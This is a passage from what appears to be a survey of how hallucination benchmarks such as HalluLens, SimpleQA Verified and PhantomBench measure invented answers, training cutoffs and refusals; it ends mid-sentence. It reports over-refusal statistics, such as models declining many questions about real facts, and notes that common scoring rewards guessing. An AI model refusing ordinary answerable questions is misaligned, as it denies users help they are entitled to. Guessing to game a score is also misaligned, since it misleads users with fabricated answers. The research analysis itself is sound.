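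perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia page versions from March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia dump. RedPajama's corpus includes a dump from March 2023, but the model trained on it had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that corpus for copies of the same pages and found that over 80% were versions from before 2023. Even recent web crawls pick up many old copies from other sites, and deduplication misses copies that differ by a few spaces or citation numbers. The Pile's makers had counteracted this by giving their Wikipedia dump three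 times its normal weight. Deduplicating the Pile removed that extra weight, and a model trained on the deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff.

The 5,000 most edited pages are probably among the most copied, so old versions may matter less for obscure articles. They also seem to matter less for documents that don't change. When Cheng and colleagues ran the test on *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected, for models whose last web crawl dated from then.

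The GoodWiki snapshot behind PreciseWikiQA dates from September 4, 2023. Suppose an editor corrected the length of a bridge on its Wikipedia page from 412 to 421 metres in June 2023, so the snapshot gives 421. A model trained on a dump from March 2023 can only have learned 412. If it answers 412, it has recalled its training data accurately, but the judge marks the answer as a hallucination, just as it would an invented 450. If the model declines to answer, PreciseWikiQA records a false refusal, although the model's training data never contained the gold answer.

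Suppose instead that the editor made the correction in January 2022. The March 2023 dump then has the right figure, but four older copies on other websites still give 412. The training data supports both answers, and the wrong one appears four times as often. A benchmark maker who checked the page for edits since the model's cutoff would catch the June 2023 correction but miss this one.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

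A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its developer says its knowledge was not updated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know of events from a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a more reliable upper limit, at least for models whose parameters and built-in instructions stay the same after release.

The stated cutoff date can also be too late. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs from models' answers alone, so their method works on closed models. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had DeepSeek-V3 turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions, and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the gold answers. They then used an algorithm to find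 dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly. The table compares these dates with the developer's stated cutoff and the one the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
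| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and their individual dates will not apply to newer models. Asking a model for its own training cutoff is clearly the worst method. The developer's stated cutoff is close to the last measured break for GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but about ten months after it for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude 3 Haiku, which Bang and colleagues tested, has a stated cutoff a month before the GoodWiki snapshot, so its training data probably lacked some of the snapshot's most recent edits.

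Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double breaks like this may correspond to separate stages of training. However, in their results, eleven models from nine developers have a first break between February 19 and 26, 2023, and the developers are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same week. A change in the web data they share, or in the mix of questions, seems a more likely cause.

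A measured break can also come before the true end of the data. Articles about an event keep appearing for months, so a corpus contains fewer documents about its final months than one collected later would. Developers may also train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data covers them, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately.

Pęzik and colleagues' data also gives a rough idea of how often a model gets full marks without the relevant knowledge. A Polish adaptation of Mistral Small got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff. They attribute these scores to guessing or to errors by the judge. They had chosen the questions to be unpredictable, so the rate for ordinary factual questions could well be higher.

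Some dataset makers leave a margin around the cutoff. *ScienceMeter* (2025), a test of scientific knowledge, does this for Llama-3.1-8B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. It treats papers published up to September 2023 as prior knowledge and papers as new only from March 2024. Pęzik and colleagues measured a break in March 2023 for that model, so a three-month margin may be too short. But news reports and scientific papers may reach a corpus at different speeds, and the March 2023 date is uncertain because a small model's scores are low throughout.

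### How often a model met the fact

A fact can pass every test so far and the model can still be unable to recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models whose training corpora they could search. A program identified the people, places and things named in each document. They then counted the relevant documents for each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of trivia and search questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence.

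BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training corpus had around ten documents relevant to the question, and over 55% when it had around 10,000. Questions about rare facts were not simply harder, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents.

To test whether frequency caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then deleted every relevant document for 100 questions at each level of frequency, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that originally had few, because the first model had also answered most of them wrongly.

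The counts overstate how many documents contain the answer. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. If those shares hold for rare facts, about three of every ten documents counted would contain the answer.

Counting the documents relevant to a fact requires a searchable corpus, and Kandpal and colleagues needed three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes. For GPT-3, whose corpus is secret, they scaled up counts from a similar open corpus. Some evidence supports this substitution. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in five open corpora, the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. But most TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and they dropped every question with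 none, so two corpora with a high correlation can still differ on whether they contain a particular rare fact.

Most researchers use proxies that are easier to compute, such as the number of links to a page or the number of people who view it. HalluLens sets its difficulty bins by harmonic centrality, a refinement of counting links. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured an entity's popularity by its monthly page views. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from 16 types of fact in the Wikidata database, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, barely more than the 16% for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

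Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. For some types of fact, such as a person's country or a sport, accuracy was high and depended little on popularity. Mallen and colleagues explain that a model can often guess a nationality from a name, and that it can answer "red" to any question about a colour and sometimes be right. True recall of the least popular facts must therefore have been below the scores of 16% and 19%.

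Newer models store more facts than these do. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, but that figure assumes larger copies of the same model trained in the same way. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still reports persistent failures on low-frequency knowledge, although larger models have improved average performance.

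Popularity is a reasonable guide to what training data covers for groups of questions, but a poor one for single facts. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write false sentences and later asked it to spot them. After sorting the sentences into 20 groups by page views, they found a rank correlation of 0.574 between popularity and the share of false sentences detected. Averaging hides the variation within each group. Page views also count visits to the whole page, while a question asks about one detail, and a famous person's page can contain facts that appear almost nowhere else. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

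How much models recall also depends on the subject area. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known questions for which sources report two different answers. Models recalled both answers for 38.7% of questions about people, organizations and events, but for only 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs and 6.2% of those about consumer products. In the two weakest areas, models gave just one of the two answers more than half the time. The paper suggests that developers' repeated use of Wikipedia may partly explain the differences between subject areas.

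### A lower bound from facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a theoretical minimum for how often some models make things up about facts missing from their training data. The result concerns arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. The paper calls any plausible statement of this kind a factoid, whether true or false.

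Their argument uses a classical method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20% of the reports in a corpus are of facts that appear exactly once, then roughly 20% of new reports will be of facts the corpus doesn't contain. They call a model calibrated if the factoids it produces with a given probability have that probability, on average, in real text. Such a model must produce unseen factoids at least about as often as real text does. Nothing in the training data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen factoids it produces are false.

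The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and each contains at most one factoid.
- Every factoid in the training data is true.
- There are many more false factoids than true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.
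- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 3*q*/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*).

Here *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *q* is the largest possible ratio of true to false factoids. The last term allows for chance in the sample.

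For example, if 200,000 of a million posts about lunches each report a lunch that no other post mentions, *M* is 0.2. If there are a million plausible false lunches for every true one, and δ is 0.01 (for 99% confidence), the term for *q* is 0.0003 and the term for chance is about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model must then invent lunches in at least 19% of its output. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum drops to about 4%. With only a thousand posts and the same share of unique lunches, the term for chance grows to 0.196, and the minimum is less than 0.5% even for a perfectly calibrated model.

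The regularity condition matters just as much. If unseen factoids are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people mention them, the term for *q* must be multiplied by *n*. In the example it becomes 300, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. It also separates two easily confused conclusions: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at about the rate of missing facts.

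The bound uses facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. A model could reproduce all the facts it saw once perfectly, and the bound would still hold. The result therefore concerns cases in which the coverage assumption fails, and it can't explain an error about a Wikipedia fact that the corpus contained. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent publication titles, since most titles appear in many places, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

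The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, because it applies to calibrated models, and the later training that makes a model decline or hedge tends to reduce calibration. OpenAI found this reduction in GPT-4, though on a multiple-choice exam rather than in free-form writing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, drops several of the simplifications. It covers errors of any kind, not only those about arbitrary facts, includes prompts, and allows the corpus to contain falsehoods and half-truths. It also extends the analysis to models that reason step by step or use search. As an illustration, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The paper also argues that common ways of grading models reward guessing.

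### Where the coverage assumption is safe

The assumption that a fact was in the training data is safest when many documents state the fact and it has not changed for years. One example is the answer to "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" Almost any large English corpus will contain it many times, and every version of the relevant pages should agree on it. If a model answers incorrectly, missing data is very unlikely to be the reason, and if it refuses to answer, the refusal is a false one.

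The Wikipedia page containing an obscure but stable fact, such as a detail about the rodent *Nesomys narindaensis*, was probably in the training corpus, but the model may have been trained on that fact only once or twice. Refusing to answer may be justified in that case, so the false refusal rate is least reliable in the harder bins of PreciseWikiQA.

It is unsafe to assume that a model learned a fact in training if the fact changed shortly before the stated cutoff or after it, or if it is a figure on which sources disagree. The assumption is also weaker for benchmarks built from product prices, local vote counts or similar records than for those built from Wikipedia, because developers have less reason to repeat such material in training.

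Benchmark makers could remove many doubtful questions without seeing any training data. Wikipedia keeps its old versions, so a program could check whether the gold answer was on the page several years before the snapshot and had not changed since. This check would exclude both corrections to the bridge's length, including the January 2022 one, which a comparison with the stated cutoff misses. It would not show how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. The best available evidence for that is a count in an open corpus.

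## Questions about things that do not exist

The third HalluLens task, NonExistentRefusal, uses questions about things made up for the test, so it does not depend on the coverage assumption. If nobody had used the name *Penapis lusitanica* before the test, no corpus describes an animal of that name, and a model that describes its habitat must have invented the habitat. The evaluator needs neither the training data nor a gold answer. A guess also cannot be right by luck, because the animal has no true habitat.

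### Two ways to invent a name

The larger part of the task, MixedEntities, recombines words from real names. The names of animals, plants and bacteria come from ITIS, a taxonomic database with over 145,000 records, and the names of medicines come from a list of 250,000 products. A program swaps words between names, for example by putting the genus of one species (the first word of its scientific name) before the second word of another's name. It discards any result already in the source list. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names, 2,000 in each of the four domains.

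Language models invent the businesses, events and product brands in the other part, GeneratedEntities. In one prompt, the user is opening a business in a certain city and wants a familiar-sounding name that doesn't exist there yet. Models often recognize names they invented themselves, so Bang and colleagues rotated the roles among Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with two models proposing names and the third combining them. They then looked up each name with the search engine Brave to confirm that it didn't exist. Three rounds of 650 names gave a total of 1,950.

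The tested model receives each name in one of ten templates, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" All ten presuppose that the thing exists. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then judges whether the response treats the thing as real. The false acceptance rate is

false acceptance rate = responses that treat the invented thing as real / all prompts.

One sentence in the HalluLens paper describes the complement of this share, but the paper's formal definition and its tables, where lower is better, match the formula.

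### False acceptance rates of models from 2024

The table gives results for seven of the thirteen models, including those with the lowest and highest averages. The average weights both parts equally, although MixedEntities has about four times as many prompts.

| Model | MixedEntities | GeneratedEntities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.48% | 2.28% | 6.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 6.58% | 13.18% |
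| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.12% | 11.16% | 29.64% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 69.08% | 10.43% | 39.75% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60.97% | 20.94% | 40.95% |
| GPT-4o | 65.89% | 18.74% | 42.31% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.74% | 77.98% | 86.36% |

Bang and colleagues write that acceptance rates were generally higher for GeneratedEntities, but their table shows lower rates there for all thirteen models. They also conclude that models are more cautious about generated names, which matches the table but contradicts their statement about acceptance rates.

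Their account of places has a similar error. They sorted the cities and countries in the prompts into three groups by how often the names appear in books. The main text gives the middle group the lowest acceptance rate, but then explains why models hallucinate more in that group. The appendix gives it the highest rate, which is the only version that fits the explanation. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can detect that it has little information about an obscure town, and has enough information about a famous city to reject an unfamiliar business there, while it is uncertain about places in between. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the models' knowledge of the places.

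Subject matter made a larger difference. GPT-4o accepted 21.83% of the invented medicines and 91.42% of the invented bacteria, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted between 9% and 14% of the invented names in each of the four domains. Developers may have trained some models to be careful about medical questions in particular, which would lower acceptance of invented medicines without improving the models' ability to recognize an unknown name.

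### Whether the name is absent from the training data

A search engine misses deleted pages and many books, so a name with no search results could still be in a model's training data. A recombined name missing from ITIS could also belong to a real species or be an older name for one, because biologists have named well over a million species and sometimes move a species to another genus. A model that recalled the species would then receive the same mark as a model that invented it. Such coincidences are probably far too rare to explain acceptance rates above 60%.

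Including a real bookshop by mistake does no harm if it left no trace in the training data, because it then works as well for the test as an invented one.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, searched a training corpus instead of the web. Their program built 62,411 names from parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and 25,510 are names of events, places and works, such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match, in any of four styles of capitalization, in Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. This version of Dolma is the training corpus of OLMo-7B, one of the 21 models in the study, so for that model the search comes close to checking directly whether a name appeared in training. For the other models, Dolma only approximates the training data. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that Dolma may lack some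 things that exist, and that it contains nothing coined after 2023.

### What a name gives away

Even a truly new name has familiar parts. The HalluLens judge's instructions include sample responses with the correct verdicts. In one, the model finds nothing on *Pseudopagurodes crinita* but describes the genus as hermit crabs, and the verdict is that the model does not believe the species exists. In another, the model writes that *Psychomyiella retortus* "appears to be a species of caddisfly", and the verdict is that the model believes the species exists. If that genus does consist of caddisflies, the second model may have recalled this and accepted the user's premise that the species exists. The response would still be mistaken, but its only detail would have come from training data. A response that also described the insect's diet would contain an invented detail, yet the false acceptance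 rate counts both responses the same way. The same difficulty arises whenever the parts are real and only the combination is new, as in the HALoGEN benchmark's questions about meetings that never took place.

A model can infer even more from the names of medicines and technical terms. A sample response for the judge describes "Acivir Cream" as an antiviral for herpes, which a model could work out from the name's similarity to aciclovir, a real herpes drug. One of Jung and Gonen's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can explain the phrase without inventing much. Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented thing as a hallucination, but they accept a response as an abstention if it openly guesses from the parts of the phrase.

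This may partly explain why Jung and Gonen's results depend on the form of the question. Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which a model doesn't abstain. The average over six open models was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what its name means. They conclude that models fabricate more readily when the question presupposes that the thing exists. The table shows results for two models from 2025 on a subset of the invented terms. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, cover only the responses it completed.

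| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.83% | 35.00% | 2.26% | 15.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.06% | 54.77% | 55.01% | 72.68% |

Gemini's high rate for meanings and low rate for dates are what one would expect if it were largely interpreting the words. GPT-OSS-20B rejected nearly all the terms when asked whether they existed, yet it supplied dates and places for most of them. Interpreting the words can't explain those answers, because a term like "entermolecule chemistry" contains no hint of a date or place.

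A high false acceptance rate doesn't prove that a model can't recognize an unfamiliar name. Mistral-7B accepted nearly all the recombined names in HalluLens, even though *The Map of Misbelief* found high uncertainty in the model's internal signals for such names.

### Models that refuse everything

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Gemma-2-27B refuses questions about both real and invented medicines, so Bang and colleagues gave it a rate of 0% for invented medicines after checking a sample of its responses. In the other three domains, it accepted 81.3% of invented names on average, and GPT-4o accepted 80.6%. With medicine included, Gemma-2-27B appears to be about five points better than GPT-4o.

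Pairing the invented things with real ones solves this problem. Suppose that a model accepts a share *a* of the invented things and refuses to answer about a share *r* of the real ones. Then

*d* = (1 − *a*) − *r*

measures how much more often it declines when the thing is invented. A model that refuses everything has *a* = 0 and *r* = 1, so *d* = 0. A model that answers everything also gets 0, as does one that refuses at random. Only a model that declines every invented thing and answers about every real one gets 1.

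HalluLens has no matched set of real names, but PreciseWikiQA's false refusals give a rough value for *r*. The table combines the two tasks.

| Model | Declined, invented things | Declined, PreciseWikiQA | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93.12% | 56.77% | 36.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.82% | 83.09% | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.36% | 15.93% | 54.43 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 60.25% | 63.64% | −3.39 |
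| GPT-4o | 57.69% | 4.13% | 53.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.64% | 7.77% | 5.87 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest false acceptance rate of the thirteen models, but it declined questions about real things almost as often as questions about nonexistent ones. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o had the largest differences between the two refusal rates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to small models that decline often, because PreciseWikiQA requires a single detail that they may never have learned, while NonExistentRefusal requires only some description. A fairer test would put real species from ITIS into the same ten templates.

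Tests of definitions show how misleading one half of such a pair can be. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), the model that rejected the most falsified definitions (96.2%) also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones, so its *d* was just 12.5 points. Only one model in the study accepted most of the correct definitions.

Jung and Gonen compared their invented names with common real names, which had at least 500 matches in Dolma, and rare real names, which had at most 15. Many models declined to answer far more often on invented names than on common ones. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest hallucination rates of the six main models, also tended to decline more often on real names. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare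 names (0.755) than with abstention on common names (0.322).

Jung and Gonen take this as a reason to use invented names as a proxy for rare ones. Comparing invented names with common ones is better for telling recall from fabrication, because a model may be right to refuse a question about a rare name.

### Information that is unavailable for other reasons

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, from September 2026, decides in advance whether the model should have access to each answer. Its 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups:

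- invented people, organizations, places, scientific concepts and works;
- events after the model's training cutoff;
- true but obscure facts;
- values blacked out of a document in the prompt.

In August 2026 the researchers tested 14 models, including Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini, on these questions. They excluded any response produced with step-by-step reasoning.

Only the blacked-out values are certain to be unavailable to the models, though the invented things are almost certain to be. Models gave correct, unqualified answers to 4.8% of the questions about later events. Those answers could be guesses, but a wrong cutoff date could also explain them. Models did the same for 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts, so many of those facts were available. The paper claims only that models are expected to have poor access to them.

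For the documents, the researchers could create exact pairs by restoring the missing value. Across 3,624 pairs, models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present. They did both in 95.8% of pairs, so they were not simply refusing every question. But this test covers information in the prompt, and the study has no matching control for questions about invented things. A model that declined every question would get full marks on two of the paper's three component scores. The third, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, would be undefined.

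The document results also predict the other results poorly. Across the 14 models, scores for invented things correlated at 0.95 with scores for later events and 0.91 with scores for obscure facts, but at −0.14 with scores for blacked-out values in the documents. The last figure is very uncertain with so few models. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on the documents. The two high correlations may partly reflect the choice of models, since four of the 14 are Claude models, which took the top four places overall.

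### Hedged answers

When asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that it could confidently provide little else. Bang and colleagues present this as a cautious answer that still accepts the plant as real. Yet their instructions to the judge give a similar answer as an example of disbelief, in which "Dalevo-M Granules" seems to be a specific medication, though not a widely recognized one. In a check of 440 responses, people agreed with the judge 94.77% of the time. An error rate of about 5% hardly affects Mistral-7B's result, but it is larger than the 2.28% rate at which Llama-3.1-405B accepted generated names as real.

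*The Map of Misbelief* marks the MixedEntities responses by hand instead of using a judge model. A response scores 1 if it explicitly admits a lack of knowledge and 0 if it fabricates, but there is still no category for a response that does both. Such responses may be fairly common. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of the 23, some of the information was false or invented.

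People can mark hedges consistently if they have clear rules. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, two people sorted 560 responses into abstentions, hedges, unqualified right answers, and unqualified wrong answers. Their agreement was 0.913 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule-based program that marked the full test reached only 0.414 against the final human labels, or 0.667 when abstentions and hedges counted as one category and unqualified answers as the other. On average, it underestimated the share of abstentions and hedges by about 14 percentage points. The error was smaller for the Claude models, so the program overstated their lead, but they kept the top four places under the human labels.

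## Fixed question sets and the scoring of refusals

HalluLens generates new questions or names for each test, whereas many other benchmarks give every model the same fixed set of questions. Bang and colleagues accept such a set as a measure of extrinsic hallucination only if the answers are in the model's training data and the scoring distinguishes refusals from wrong answers.

### Which existing sets qualify

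SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, comes close to meeting both. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes it as a set of 4,326 short factual questions, hard enough that GPT-4o got fewer than half of them right. According to Bang and colleagues, about 80% of the questions come from Wikipedia, and a judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate as HalluLens defines it is 100% minus one of SimpleQA's published metrics, the share of attempted answers that are correct. Models also rank in a similar order on SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA.

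However, most SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, for which the coverage assumption is weaker. For example, 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

PopQA meets the first criterion about as well, since its questions are also based on Wikipedia, but it scores answers only as right or wrong. Bang and colleagues suggest adding a judge model to identify refusals, which could be done without changing the questions.

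TruthfulQA is hard to repair as a benchmark for extrinsic hallucination because it tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models usually learn these from documents that state them, so repeating one is not an extrinsic hallucination. If anything, a wrong answer that matches a well-known myth is evidence of recall. Other wrong answers may be invented, but TruthfulQA scores both kinds the same.

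TruthfulQA is usually scored as a multiple-choice test, which adds further problems. The option whose words have the highest total log probability under the model counts as the model's answer. The model never writes a response, so it can't decline in its own words. An option may also win because its tone resembles the model's usual style. Bang and colleagues found over 200 questions, about a quarter of the set, on which Llama-3.1-405B was marked wrong but may have been right. On some questions the gold answer is a refusal, such as "I have no comment", so a model that picks an informative answer loses the point.

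FreshQA fails the first criterion because it asks for current facts, so a model loses points for recalling outdated ones. A benchmark maker can avoid this by writing the date into the question. The FACTS Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers never change or that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Wikipedia must also support every answer. But the test keeps only questions that are difficult for models, which probably favours facts that seldom appear in training data.

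### What a penalty for wrong answers does

Most benchmarks don't meet the second criterion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular ones and finds that nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

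Under this scoring, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess earns 0.0027 points on average, while a refusal earns none. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

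A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is above the threshold

*t* = λ/(1 + λ).

Solving for the penalty gives λ = *t*/(1 − *t*). With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, when it is above 90%. For a threshold of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.

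The paper proposes that mainstream benchmarks state the threshold in the question, as some school exams do. If the threshold is unstated, models can't adapt to the penalty for errors, so a cautious model does best when the penalty is heavy and a bold one when it is light. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, also recommends that tests state how they penalize errors.

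The PreciseWikiQA results given earlier show how much a ranking can depend on the penalty. With the shares of right and wrong answers for GPT-4o on the left and those for Llama-3.1-405B on the right, the two scores are equal when

52.59 − 43.28λ = 31.62 − 11.61λ,

which gives λ = 20.97/31.67, or about 0.66. GPT-4o leads below that penalty and Llama-3.1-405B leads above it.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | A model that always refuses |
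|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52.59 | 31.62 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 30.95 | 25.82 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 9.31 | 20.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −77.25 | −3.21 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.66 corresponds to a threshold of about 40%. For every hundred questions, GPT-4o attempted about 53 more than Llama-3.1-405B, getting 21 more right and 32 more wrong. About 40% of the additional answers were therefore right, so they raise GPT-4o's score only if the threshold is lower than that. With a penalty of 3, both models score lower than one that refuses every question.

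These scores apply a penalty that neither model was told about before answering. GPT-4o might have declined far more often if the question had stated a threshold of 75%. The table compares the two models' default behavior and provides little evidence of how well either could judge its own knowledge.

### SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, which left 2,664. They then dropped 809 whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages. They did this to respect publishers' choices, but it also makes the coverage assumption safer, because some of these facts may appear on very few other sites. After balancing topics and types of answer, they checked the remaining questions against several sources and discarded those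 with ambiguous or conflicting answers.

When several questions were similar, the selection for the new set favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. A final step removed 73 questions that leading models all got right. The error rates therefore describe deliberately hard questions, and the selection may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. GPT-4o, whose wrong answers helped determine the selection, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher.

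Under the new instructions, the judge marks a response that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, so a model can't get credit by naming every plausible answer. For many numerical questions, the gold answer now includes an acceptable range. For example, the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The range is fair to a model that recalls a slightly different published figure, but it also makes a lucky estimate more likely.

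The table shows results for five models without access to search, as of September 2025. The hallucination rate is 100% minus the published accuracy on attempted questions.

| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 44.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 64.5% | 34.9 |
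| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 45.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 57.2% | 24.6 |

Claude Opus 4 was about as accurate as GPT-5 when it answered, but its F1 was 24 points lower because it declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted. If a model attempts a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *c* of all questions right, this simplifies to

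F1 = 2*c*/(1 + *a*).

F1 thus has an implicit confidence threshold. One more answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. The threshold is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only about 14% for Claude Opus 4. F1 does penalize wrong answers, but so lightly that a weak model can raise its score with guesses that are probably wrong. If Claude Opus 4 had guessed at every question it declined and been right 15% of the time, its F1 would have risen from 28.3 to 28.9, while its wrong answers would have grown from 16% of all questions to 71%.

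### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) imposes a heavier penalty. Its authors work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences. An automated agent writes the questions from recent authoritative publications, then revises or removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

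The tested model has no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and they explain that declining is better than being wrong. A judge model sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The main score is

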